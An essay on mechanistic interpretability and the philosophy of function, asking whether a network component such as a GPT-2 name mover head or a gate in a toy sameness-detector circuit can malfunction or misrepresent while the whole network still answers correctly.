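# Can a network component malfunction when the whole network still answers correctly?

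## What it would mean for a part to be wrong while the answer is right

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a trained network on many inputs, change some of those numbers and observe the effect on the output. They often then make a claim about one part, such as that a neuron detects curves or that a unit tracks the subject of a sentence. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, which applies philosophy of cognitive science to such claims, quotes a description of one part as "looking for the eyes and whiskers of a cat".

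Verbs like "detect" and "track" imply a standard, since something that detects curves can also miss one. So it seems fair to ask whether a part of a network can be wrong about the property it detects or tracks on an input that the network as a whole still answers correctly. This would be a masked error, a mistake hidden by something later in the computation. In bookkeeping, two wrong entries can cancel and leave the total right, but the receipts still show what each entry should have been. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design the training procedure, which determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody specified what any given neuron is for, so a trained network has no equivalent of receipts for its parts.

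### The working vocabulary

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. At each token's position it carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a running sum: the token's starting values plus the output of every layer so far. After three layers it is

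h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the starting value, each a is the output of an attention layer and each m is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a block that processes every position separately. Layers only add to the stream. A later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

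An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer. It moves information between positions. For the current token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, reads from each position in proportion to its weight, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a word when its weight on that word is high.

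At the end, the network turns the stream into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as scores, or unnormalised probabilities, for the next token. Researchers often look at the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Since the stream is a sum, the logit difference is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step, and each head contributes directly to it. Suppose three heads contribute +3, +2 and −1. The total is +4 and the network gives the right answer, although the third head's contribution favoured the wrong one. A transformer's arithmetic therefore allows masked errors, if a contribution towards the wrong answer counts as an error at all.

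To find out what a part contributes, researchers interfere with it. Ablation replaces its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. The last of these is also called activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

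A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose to explain one behaviour. The parts can be neurons, attention heads, whole layers, or directions in activation space (particular combinations of many neurons' values). "Component" can refer to any of these.

### Name movers in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit for a small piece of grammar in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven groups, that together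 carry out something like this rule.

| Group | Where the heads attend in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | From the word after the first "John" back to that "John" | Leave information about the name on the following word |
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
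| S-inhibition heads | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover heads | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy the name into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | From the last word to the names | Lower the score of whichever name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Varies from head to head | Take over when an experimenter ablates the name movers |

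The claim about the name movers is that they attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues report that the three name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. To test the copying, they calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of samples for the name movers, against less than 20% for an average head.

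A name mover head can copy correctly while attending to the wrong name. An average attention of 0.59 to the correct name is compatible with prompts on which a name mover attends mostly to "John". On such a prompt the head would copy "John", but the network might still answer "Mary" if the other heads contributed enough.

There is good evidence that an error in some heads can make the whole network answer wrongly when other heads do not compensate. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which it ranked the subject above the indirect object. In a separate test set, they traced 137 errors that the published circuit had failed to reproduce. Other words in the sentence, such as the object being given, altered the output of the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers then attended more to the subject and copied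 it. When Zhang and colleagues fed only this altered inhibition signal into the published circuit, the circuit gave the same wrong name as the full model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

The name movers may not have done anything wrong there. They copied what they attended to, and other heads supplied the signal that steers their attention. One could equally well place the fault in the S-inhibition heads, or in whatever fed them. Even when the answer is plainly wrong, finding the faulty part requires deciding which head has which job.

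### Four things "wrong" can mean

A system failure, meaning a wrong answer by the whole network, is the easiest kind of failure to recognise, but even this depends on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names, and GPT-2 small scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the same model write its own continuation and required the first word to be the right name. Accuracy on their 300 prompts was 79.7%. Most of the failures came from prompts in which "the keys" were handed over, where the model failed on 42 of 45. Their rule counts a continuation that starts with neither name as a failure, which a comparison of the two names can't detect. Anyone who claims that a part erred while the answer was right therefore has to say how the answer was scored.

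To interpret a component's activation, a researcher needs a rule, for instance that a high value means "this name is a repeat". The component's internal state is inaccurate on any input where the rule gives a false result. Inaccuracy in this sense is easy to establish, but it reveals little about the component, since another researcher could use a different rule.

A network state misrepresents the input only if it has a content of its own and that content is false. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the vehicle of a representation, which is the neuron or direction inside the network, from its content, which is the outside condition that the vehicle stands for. A reading might be inaccurate because a researcher assigned the wrong content to a vehicle, but a misrepresentation must be false regardless of what content anyone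 assigns. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* requires the state to be wrong "by its own lights", with no further interpreter supplying the standard.

Statistics alone cannot meet that requirement. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who puts on prismatic glasses that flip the image and at first reaches left for things on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet its states carry exactly as much information about location as anyone else's, because the flipped image depends on the scene just as reliably as the normal one. The paper also discusses electrical outlets that look like faces. Suppose a brain area responds to such outlets exactly as it does to faces. Judged by correlation, the area accurately signals "face or face-like outlet" and never errs. Responding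 to an outlet is a mistake only if the area's task is to pick out people.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore require more than correlation. Drawing on earlier work by Harding, they set three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. Under the third condition, a part of a network that could never be wrong would not represent anything.

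Finally, a malfunction is a component's failure to do what it should do, whatever fixes the "should". Some philosophers use this notion to explain content. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of work by Karen Neander, they start from the functions of the devices that produce and consume a representation, and apply the difference between function and malfunction to what the representation means. On such views, misrepresentation and malfunction are closely related but distinct. Baker and colleagues mention an animal whose internal alarm for predators goes off far too often. Fleeing from nothing does little harm and staying beside a predator does a great deal, so the bias is useful. The alarm is working as it should even though most of its signals are false. The philosopher Josefa Toribio likewise allows for misrepresentation in a system that is not malfunctioning. Malfunction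 without misrepresentation also seems possible. A name mover that attended to "Mary" and then wrote nothing into the stream would fail to move a name, without any state that represents something false.

The difficult case is a component that misrepresents something or malfunctions while the whole network still answers correctly. Merely inaccurate states are common even when the answer is right, because any key a researcher tries for interpreting states will be wrong somewhere.

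### The sameness detector

This question is easier to think through with a circuit of three gates than with a language model, where every claim about an attention head's job is open to dispute. Geiger and colleagues use a three-gate circuit that solves a task from animal psychology. The objects in a pair are either the same or different, and the task is to decide whether two pairs are alike in this respect. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match, as with two circles and two squares, or if neither does, and "no" if only one does.

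Four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each take the value 0 or 1. Gate B₁ outputs 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. Gate C does the same for the outputs of B₁ and B₂, and its output is the answer. All three are XNOR gates. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network that had learned this task had the circuit as a causal abstraction, meaning a simpler causal model whose variables and interventions match those of the network.

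On their account, B₂ represents whether the values in the second pair are the same. In their example of misrepresentation, A₃ and A₄ are both 1 but B₂ is forced to 0. The gate then has the value for "different" although the pair is the same, and the final answer is wrong. They add in brackets that this assumes B₁ is not misrepresenting its own pair at the same time.

The proviso matters because C is an XNOR gate. Changing one of its inputs always changes its output, but changing both leaves the output the same. The answer is therefore wrong when exactly one of the two gates is wrong, and still right when both are.

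Three altered versions of the circuit make use of this. In case 1, B₁ and B₂ both output 0 instead of the correct 1 on the pair (1,1). In case 2, both gates output the opposite of the correct value on every pair. Case 3 keeps the defective gates of case 1 and adds an AND unit for each pair, which outputs 1 only on (1,1). For each pair, C receives a 1 if either the gate or the AND unit outputs 1. The AND unit is a compensator, a component whose effect cancels or corrects another component's error.

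| Pair | Correct gate | Gate in cases 1 and 3 | Gate in case 2 | AND unit in case 3 | What C receives in case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0,1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Over all 16 inputs the three circuits behave as follows. The "gates" columns give the outputs of B₁ and B₂ in that order.

| Input | Correct answer | Case 1: gates | Case 1: answer | Case 2: gates | Case 2: answer | Case 3: gates | Case 3: answer |
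|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 00 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 00 01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 00 10 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 00 11 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 01 00 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 01 01 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 01 10 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 01 11 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
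| 10 00 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 10 01 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 10 10 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 10 11 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 11 00 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 01 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 11 10 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 11 11 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

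In case 1, the nine inputs with no (1,1) pair run without error. On the six with exactly one such pair, the answer is wrong. On the remaining input, (1,1,1,1), both gates err and the answer is right. B₁ receives the same two bits and gives the same output there as on (1,1,0,0), where its output leads to a wrong answer, and the same is true of B₂ on (0,1,1,1). It would be odd to call a gate broken on one input and sound on another when its own bits and output are the same on both. But if an engineer repairs only B₁, then on (1,1,1,1) B₁ outputs 1, B₂ still outputs 0, and the answer becomes wrong. So while B₂ is unrepaired, the network answers correctly on this input only if B₁ errs too.

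Case 2 never gives a wrong answer. Both gates are inaccurate on all 16 inputs if 1 means "same", but perfect if 1 means "different". The case resembles the prismatic glasses, with one difference: the wearer reaches the wrong way because the rest of the body is still adapted to the normal image, whereas gate C only compares its two inputs and works equally well with either convention. Repairing only one gate would make all 16 answers wrong. Someone who built the circuit from a diagram specifying two XNOR gates would still say that the wrong parts had been installed, but someone who found the circuit without a diagram would have little reason to say so.

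Case 3 also answers all 16 inputs correctly, and its gates have the same truth table as those in case 1. On the seven inputs that contain a (1,1) pair, at least one gate outputs 0 for a matching pair, and an AND unit compensates. The circuit can be described as two defective sameness gates, each with an AND unit that corrects for the defect. It can also be described as having no defects, with one unit detecting two zeros, the unit next to it detecting two ones, and the two together detecting sameness. Replacing either gate with a correct one would change no answers. Removing both AND units would turn the circuit back into case 1, with its six wrong answers. Does that make the gates faulty while the AND units are in place?

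## The view that a part's job is its contribution to the whole system

On one influential view, a part's only job is what it contributes to the system around it. The gates in case 3 help the circuit answer correctly, so on this view they are not faulty. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed the view in *Functional Analysis* (1975), where he asked what biologists explain when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood.

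### Functional analysis

Most of Cummins's predecessors took statements about the heart's function to explain why animals have hearts. He objected that circulation does not bring hearts into existence, and that an artificial pump would circulate the blood too. On his account, the heart's function explains how an animal circulates its blood. More generally, the functions of parts explain the capacities of the systems that contain them.

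A researcher starts with a capacity of a whole system, such as the circulatory system's capacity to deliver oxygen and calories to the tissues. The next step is to break this down into simpler capacities of the parts: the heart pumps, the arteries convey blood, the kidneys filter it and the valves keep it moving in one direction. The researcher then shows how these fit together, in a way that a flow diagram could capture, so that the whole system delivers the oxygen. A part's function is whichever of its capacities this explanation uses. Stated exactly, the function of X in a system S is to φ, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to ψ, when two conditions hold:

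- X is capable of φ-ing in S;
- A is a good explanation of how S can ψ, and it relies in part on X's capacity to φ.

The heart also makes sounds, but this is not its function in the circulatory system because the sounds do not help to explain how oxygen reaches the tissues. The definition does not refer to benefit or history. Cummins says that enabling flight would still be a function of pigeons' wings even if flying stopped helping the species to survive.

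He also thought an analysis was more worthwhile when the parts' capacities were less sophisticated than the capacity of the whole and different from it in kind, and when the organisation connecting the parts was complex. The sameness detector meets these standards only to a modest degree, since it explains one comparison by three smaller ones.

### From mechanisms to circuits

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, applied the idea to mechanisms, which are parts and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. A part's role function is what it contributes to such a mechanism. A full description of that role must include where the part sits, when it acts and which other parts it acts on.

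Craver uses a glass of gin to show what organisation adds. Stirring the gin or exchanging one spoonful for another leaves its volume unchanged, but a heart and a kidney cannot be exchanged like this. A transformer resembles both cases. The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference add up in any order, but the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, which they can do only because they come earlier in the network.

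Craver distinguishes between isolated and contextual descriptions of a part. An isolated description, such as "the heart contracts", leaves out everything around the part. A contextual description, such as "the heart distributes oxygen and calories", presupposes blood, vessels and a supply of oxygen. This distinction helps with a puzzle from case 1. The isolated description of gate B₁ is the same on (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1), but the contextual description differs because B₁'s output makes the first answer wrong and the second one right.

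Circuit research looks much like this kind of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, describes reverse engineering, one of the field's two main approaches, as decomposing a network into components and trying to identify what each is for. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has the form that Cummins described. The capacity to explain is completing a sentence with the indirect object. The simpler capacities are spotting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the name that remains.

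Craver notes that scientists test claims about roles by removing, adding, moving and substituting parts, and ablation and activation patching do similar things to a network's activations. Such experiments do not always identify the role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes showing that a component is causally relevant from identifying its computational role. If ablating a head lowers the score for "Mary", the head may copy names, or it may influence another head that does.

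### Why a harmless deviation might not be a failure

Suppose a name mover head puts most of its attention on "John" on some prompt, and the network still answers "Mary" by a wide margin. A defender of role functions can argue that nothing has failed. The head's job comes from an explanation of how the network picks the right name, and here the network did pick it. A full account of how this happened would include the head's actual attention, what the other heads contributed and the resulting total. The account would not need the claim that the head should have attended elsewhere, and anyone who makes that claim has to explain where this standard comes from.

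Engineers routinely accept small deviations. If the rest of a digital circuit treats any voltage above 2 volts as a 1, a gate that outputs 3.1 volts does the same job as one that outputs 3.4. Likewise, if other heads always make up for a name mover's stray attention, one could say that the name mover's job never required perfect attention.

This argument is most convincing in case 3. The gates there behave like NOR gates, a standard component, and an engineer could have built the circuit from NOR and AND gates on purpose. This simpler description predicts every output that a description of two defects and two corrections does. Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition, and they would judge each proposed decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

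The argument is much weaker in case 1, because a capacity covers many inputs. B₁'s behaviour does no harm on (1,1,1,1), where two errors happen to cancel, but the same behaviour produces wrong answers on three other inputs. If a part's job is its contribution to a general capacity, the correct answer on that one input is a weak reason to say that B₁ is doing its job.

### The objection that role functions cannot malfunction

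However, a defender of role functions may not be able to say that B₁ fails on any input. Cummins's definition requires a part to be capable of performing its function. In case 1, B₁ can't output 1 for (1,1), so signalling sameness is not its function. It can signal two zeros, and always does. The circuit then lacks the capacity to compare every combination of pairs, but each of its parts performs its function.

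The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a simple version of the standard objection to role functions: if a part's functions are among the dispositions it actually has, it cannot have the function of doing something it has no disposition to do. Biologists would say that a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even though it can no longer do so. But if functions are actual dispositions, the gland lost that function when it lost the ability.

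A broken part may also have a role in some other process. Craver points out that heart disease and cardiac arrhythmia have mechanisms too, which one can analyse in the same way as healthy circulation. For him, the relevant process is whichever one somebody wants to understand, build, control or predict. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions depend on a perspective in this way, so do the levels of a mechanism. In an analysis of how GPT-2 small comes to answer "John", the S-inhibition heads' role is to send the misleading signal that Zhang and colleagues found, and they perform it.

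The objection concerns parts that have lost a capacity. A part that keeps the capacity but does not exercise it on some occasion still meets Cummins's condition, like a healthy heart that skips a beat. This distinction is less helpful for neural networks, because a trained network computes the same activations for a fixed prompt every time, apart from rounding. A head that wrongly attends to "John" on that prompt will always do so. Whether it has the capacity to attend to the right name there depends on how broadly one describes the capacity. The head can attend to the right name in sentences of this kind, though it occasionally does not, but it cannot do so in this particular sentence.

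Some defenders of role functions accept the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Davies, who argued in 2001 that biology doesn't need a naturalistic notion of malfunction. In interpretability, "this head made a mistake" would then mean "this head did something that the researchers' description did not predict". Geiger, Harding and Icard require that a representation be able to misrepresent, and the standard for misrepresentation would have to come from something other than role functions.

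Another reply assigns functions to types of part. On this view, a stopped heart malfunctions because it is still a heart, and the function of hearts is to pump blood. The reply only works if we can sort parts into types without looking at what each part currently does. Anatomy lets us do this for hearts. GPT-2 small's attention heads all have the same architecture but play many different roles, so "attention head" is too broad a type to have a single function. "Name mover head" is narrow enough, but Wang and colleagues put a head in that group because it attends to the right name and copies it. A head that did neither would not count as a name mover, so it could not be a defective one. Comparing a head with its counterparts in other copies of the network does not help either, because every copy has the same weights and the head behaves identically in each.

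A head can still belong to the group because of what it does on most prompts, even if it departs from the pattern on a few. This leads to the reply, which the encyclopedia attributes to Boorse, Craver and Lewens, that abnormal functioning is statistically atypical functioning. In case 1, B₁'s output agrees with sameness on three of the four pairs, and the exception is (1,1).

But what is typical depends on the inputs. If the four pairs are equally frequent, B₁ signals sameness correctly 75% of the time. If (1,1) makes up 70% of the pairs, the figure drops to 30%, and outputting 0 for a matching pair becomes normal for the gate, even though the gate itself has not changed. Researchers choose the prompts on which they study a network, so they would partly be choosing what counts as a malfunction. If a test set contained only Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts about "the keys", success would be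 atypical.

A part's whole purpose can also be something it rarely does. The backup name movers take over only after an ablation, which never happens in ordinary use, so their taking over would be a malfunction by a purely statistical standard.

A more basic difficulty is that the statistics depend on how we describe what B₁ does. If it "signals sameness", it has one exception in four, but if it "signals two zeros", it has none. If we always choose the description with the fewest exceptions, the errors disappear. We need a reason to prefer "signals sameness" anyway, and the natural one is that the circuit is *supposed* to compare pairs for sameness.

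### Jobs that come from people's purposes

Iwan Williams, first author on *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, has built a theory on reasons of this kind. Williams presented it as *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference in July 2026. Metasemantics is the study of what gives a representation its content. The theory is meant to replace etiological functions, which a part has because of its history, such as what training selected it for.

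On Williams's account, an AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict the next token. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it helps the system do G. So if people use GPT-2 small to complete sentences sensibly, its name movers have the deployment function of copying names, even though the model's builders knew nothing about name movers.

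Cummins had criticised theories of this kind. If a part's function is its contribution to a function of the whole, then the function of the whole must be explained either by a still larger system or not at all. Williams answers that it comes from human intentions. Cummins allowed that use can also confer a function. He imagined a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used to tell the time for centuries. For them it works as a sundial, though nobody put it there for that purpose.

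The people who use the sundial can see that the fragment casts the shadow, but engineers know far less about the components of a trained network. Williams reports that the philosopher C. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. This requirement is plausible for ordinary artefacts, since an engineer who puts a valve in a pump to prevent backflow needs some idea of what valves do. The people who train a language model choose an architecture, data and an objective, but they have no beliefs about the particular head that will end up copying names, so it is hard to see how they could intend it to copy them.

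Williams replies that an intention about the whole can indirectly give its parts functions. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea, which the plates help it do. Williams concludes that forming plates is the minerals' function.

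Hurshman could accept all of this chemistry, including that the plates explain the concrete's durability, and still reject the conclusion. The two sides disagree about whether the Romans' purpose makes it true that the minerals are *supposed* to form plates. Williams has some support here, because if a sea wall crumbled because its minerals formed no plates, a modern engineer would say that the minerals had not done their job, without first asking what the builders believed about minerals.

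According to Williams, an account of functions for AI representations should do three things: allow parts to malfunction, allow them to misrepresent, and fit what interpretability researchers want to explain. Role functions do not allow for malfunction. Deployment functions are meant to, because the system is supposed to do something, so a component that does not make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning. A component whose function is to carry information about some property misrepresents if it fails to do so. Williams grants that etiological functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, but thinks they fit the research less well. Researchers look inside models to predict failures and correct bad behaviour in the tasks people now use the models for, and training may have stabilised components in other roles.

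The point about current use is persuasive. But the account of malfunction depends heavily on the word "characteristic", because the purpose of the whole system requires only that its answers be right. One could fix case 1 by replacing both gates with correct ones, or by keeping the gates and adding the two AND units of case 3. The circuit's purpose therefore doesn't settle whether it has two broken gates or lacks two AND units. Calling the gates broken requires the further claim that signalling sameness is *their* characteristic contribution, which raises the earlier questions about types and usual behaviour. The concrete example avoids this problem because it includes only one way of resisting the sea.

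Failing to carry information also does not imply misrepresenting something, since an attention head that writes nothing into the residual stream fails without representing anything false.

People may also use the same system for opposing purposes. A company may deploy a chatbot that is meant to refuse to write malware, while an attacker uses it to write some. A component that triggers refusals contributes to the company's purpose and obstructs the attacker's. Williams's definition includes designers, deployers and users without ranking them, so the component has a job relative only to the company's purpose. These questions remain open. In November 2026 Williams spoke on the subject again at the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, where the organisers asked whether AI needs a theory modelled on artefacts and what role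 human intentions should play in it.

### When the system did not need the contribution

A part that has a job may not have it on an input that the system would have answered correctly without the part. Ernest Nagel's account of functions supports this doubt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Nagel took a statement about the heart's function to mean that organisms with circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. A part's function would then be something that the system cannot do without the part.

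Cummins replied that the function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, even though a person with a healthy right kidney does not need the left one for this. He also imagined scientists who at first knew only of the left kidney. If an organ's function had to be something the body needed that organ to do, whatever they said about the left kidney's function would have been false, because there was a second kidney they had not found.

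The same thing happens with the three attention heads from the earlier example, which contribute +3, +2 and −1 to the logit difference, for a total of +4. Without the first head the total is +1, and without the second it is +2, so the answer is still right and neither head was necessary. Without both, the total is −1 and the answer is wrong. If a head had a job only where the answer depended on it, neither of these two heads would have had a job here, even though together they produced the answer.

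So a part can have a job on an input even if the system could handle that input without the part. If parts can fail at their jobs at all, they can also fail on such inputs. A left kidney that has stopped working has failed, even in a person whose right kidney keeps the blood clean. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that every part did its job.

We likewise need to distinguish a component's deployment function from its effect on a single input. In case 1, the network answers (1,1,1,1) correctly only because both gates output 0. If we applied Williams's definition to this input alone, B₁'s job there would be to output 0 for a matching pair, and a repaired gate would count as failing.

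### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers routinely deal with masked errors, and they distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A *failure* occurs when a system delivers incorrect service. An *error* is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that could lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, such as a broken wire or a mistake in the code. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it reaches the output.

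Triple redundancy is a standard way to stop errors from becoming failures. Three replicas of a component compute the same thing, and a voter passes on the majority's output. Suppose the component is the sameness gate and replica 3 has the defect from case 1.

| Pair | Replica 1 | Replica 2 | Replica 3 | Voter's output | State of replica 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fault dormant |
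| 0,1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fault dormant |
| 1,0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fault dormant |
| 1,1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Error, outvoted |

The voter's output is right for every pair, but replica 3 is still faulty because it outputs 0 for (1,1) when its specification requires 1. If we treat the replica as a system in its own right, it has failed, but the larger system of three replicas and the voter has had an error without failing.

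Engineers care about the outvoted replica because it makes the system more likely to give a wrong answer. Suppose a sound replica outputs the wrong bit with probability 0.01, independently of the others. With three sound replicas, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298. If replica 3 is always wrong on (1,1), the majority is wrong on that pair whenever at least one of the other two is, which has probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, about 67 times as high. Replacing replica 3 therefore makes sense even if the system has never given a wrong answer.

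For the sameness detector, a written specification and the other standards give different verdicts on the gates:

| Standard | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role function | No malfunction: the gates signal two zeros | No malfunction: the gates signal difference | No malfunction: the gates signal two zeros |
| Usual behaviour, if all pairs are equally frequent and one describes the gates of cases 1 and 3 as signalling sameness | Malfunction on (1,1), masked on (1,1,1,1) | No malfunction: the gates always signal difference | Malfunction on (1,1), always masked |
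| Deployment function | Malfunction on (1,1), if signalling sameness is the gates' characteristic contribution | No malfunction: the gates help by signalling difference | No malfunction, if the gates and the AND units share the work |
| Written specification for two XNOR gates | Errors on (1,1), masked on (1,1,1,1) | Errors on every input, all masked | Errors on (1,1), always masked |

Hurshman's argument allows the verdicts in the last row if an engineer chose the gates. If training had produced the same circuit, its gates would have no functions derived from intentions, so they could not fail to perform such functions.

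### What could replace a specification

Nobody wrote a specification for the parts of a trained network. One test, borrowed from triple redundancy, is to compare parts that do the same work and suspect the one that differs. This is reasonable for replicas, because an engineer built them to be alike. GPT-2 small's three name movers do similar work, but nobody required them to agree on every prompt. Parts that agree can also all be wrong. In case 1, the two gates respond to (1,1) in the same way, and both are wrong if their job is to signal sameness.

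An artefact's compensatory mechanisms might show what counts as broken. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they do, even if no designer explicitly intended it. On this view, if several mechanisms all keep the same thing stable, the artefact is broken when it loses that thing. A voter, for example, compares three outputs and discards the one that disagrees, so someone who found the circuit without any documentation could infer that the replicas are supposed to agree.

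The AND units in case 3 do not support the same inference. An AND unit receives the pair of inputs but not the gate's output, so it outputs 1 on (1,1) whether or not the gate is defective. One can say that it corrects the gate on (1,1), where the gate outputs 0 for a matching pair. But one could equally say that the gate corrects the AND unit on (0,0), where the AND unit outputs 0 for a matching pair and the gate outputs 1. The circuit's current behaviour gives no reason to call one the defect and the other the correction, but its history might. It would be much more natural to call the AND units a correction if they had developed after the gates, in response to the wrong answers the gates were causing.

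## The view that training gives a part its job

According to some theories of function, the circuit's history would determine which part of case 3 is the correction. In these theories, a part's job is whatever past effect explains why the part is still there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such theories dominate philosophers' discussion of functions that allow for malfunction. For a neural network, the relevant history is training.

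### Functions from the past

Larry Wright argued in 1973 that saying the heart's function is to pump blood means that hearts are there because they pump blood. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied this idea to natural selection. Animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more descendants, who inherited such hearts. Pumping therefore helps explain why animals have hearts today, but the thumping sound hearts make does not. Philosophers call functions of this kind etiological, from the Greek word for "cause". Cummins objected that circulation does not bring hearts into existence. Defenders of the theory can reply that although an animal's circulation does not produce its own heart, circulation in its ancestors is part of the reason it has one.

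Neander's definition of 1991 says, roughly, that the function of an item X in an organism O is to do what items of X's type did in O's ancestors, provided that doing it

- contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is their success in passing on genes, including through relatives;
- caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces X.

Both conditions concern the past, so a stopped heart still has the job of pumping, because pumping is why animals kept hearts. A part can also have a job it rarely succeeds at. Most sperm cells never reach an egg, but the few that fertilised one explain why sperm cells exist.

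The theory needs a limit on how far back to look. The ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but a penguin's flippers are not defective wings. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection. A trait that every member of a species has can still have undergone recent selection, because harmful mutations keep arising and selection removes them. Schwartz proposed in 1999 that a trait keeps its function through periods without such variation as long as it remains useful.

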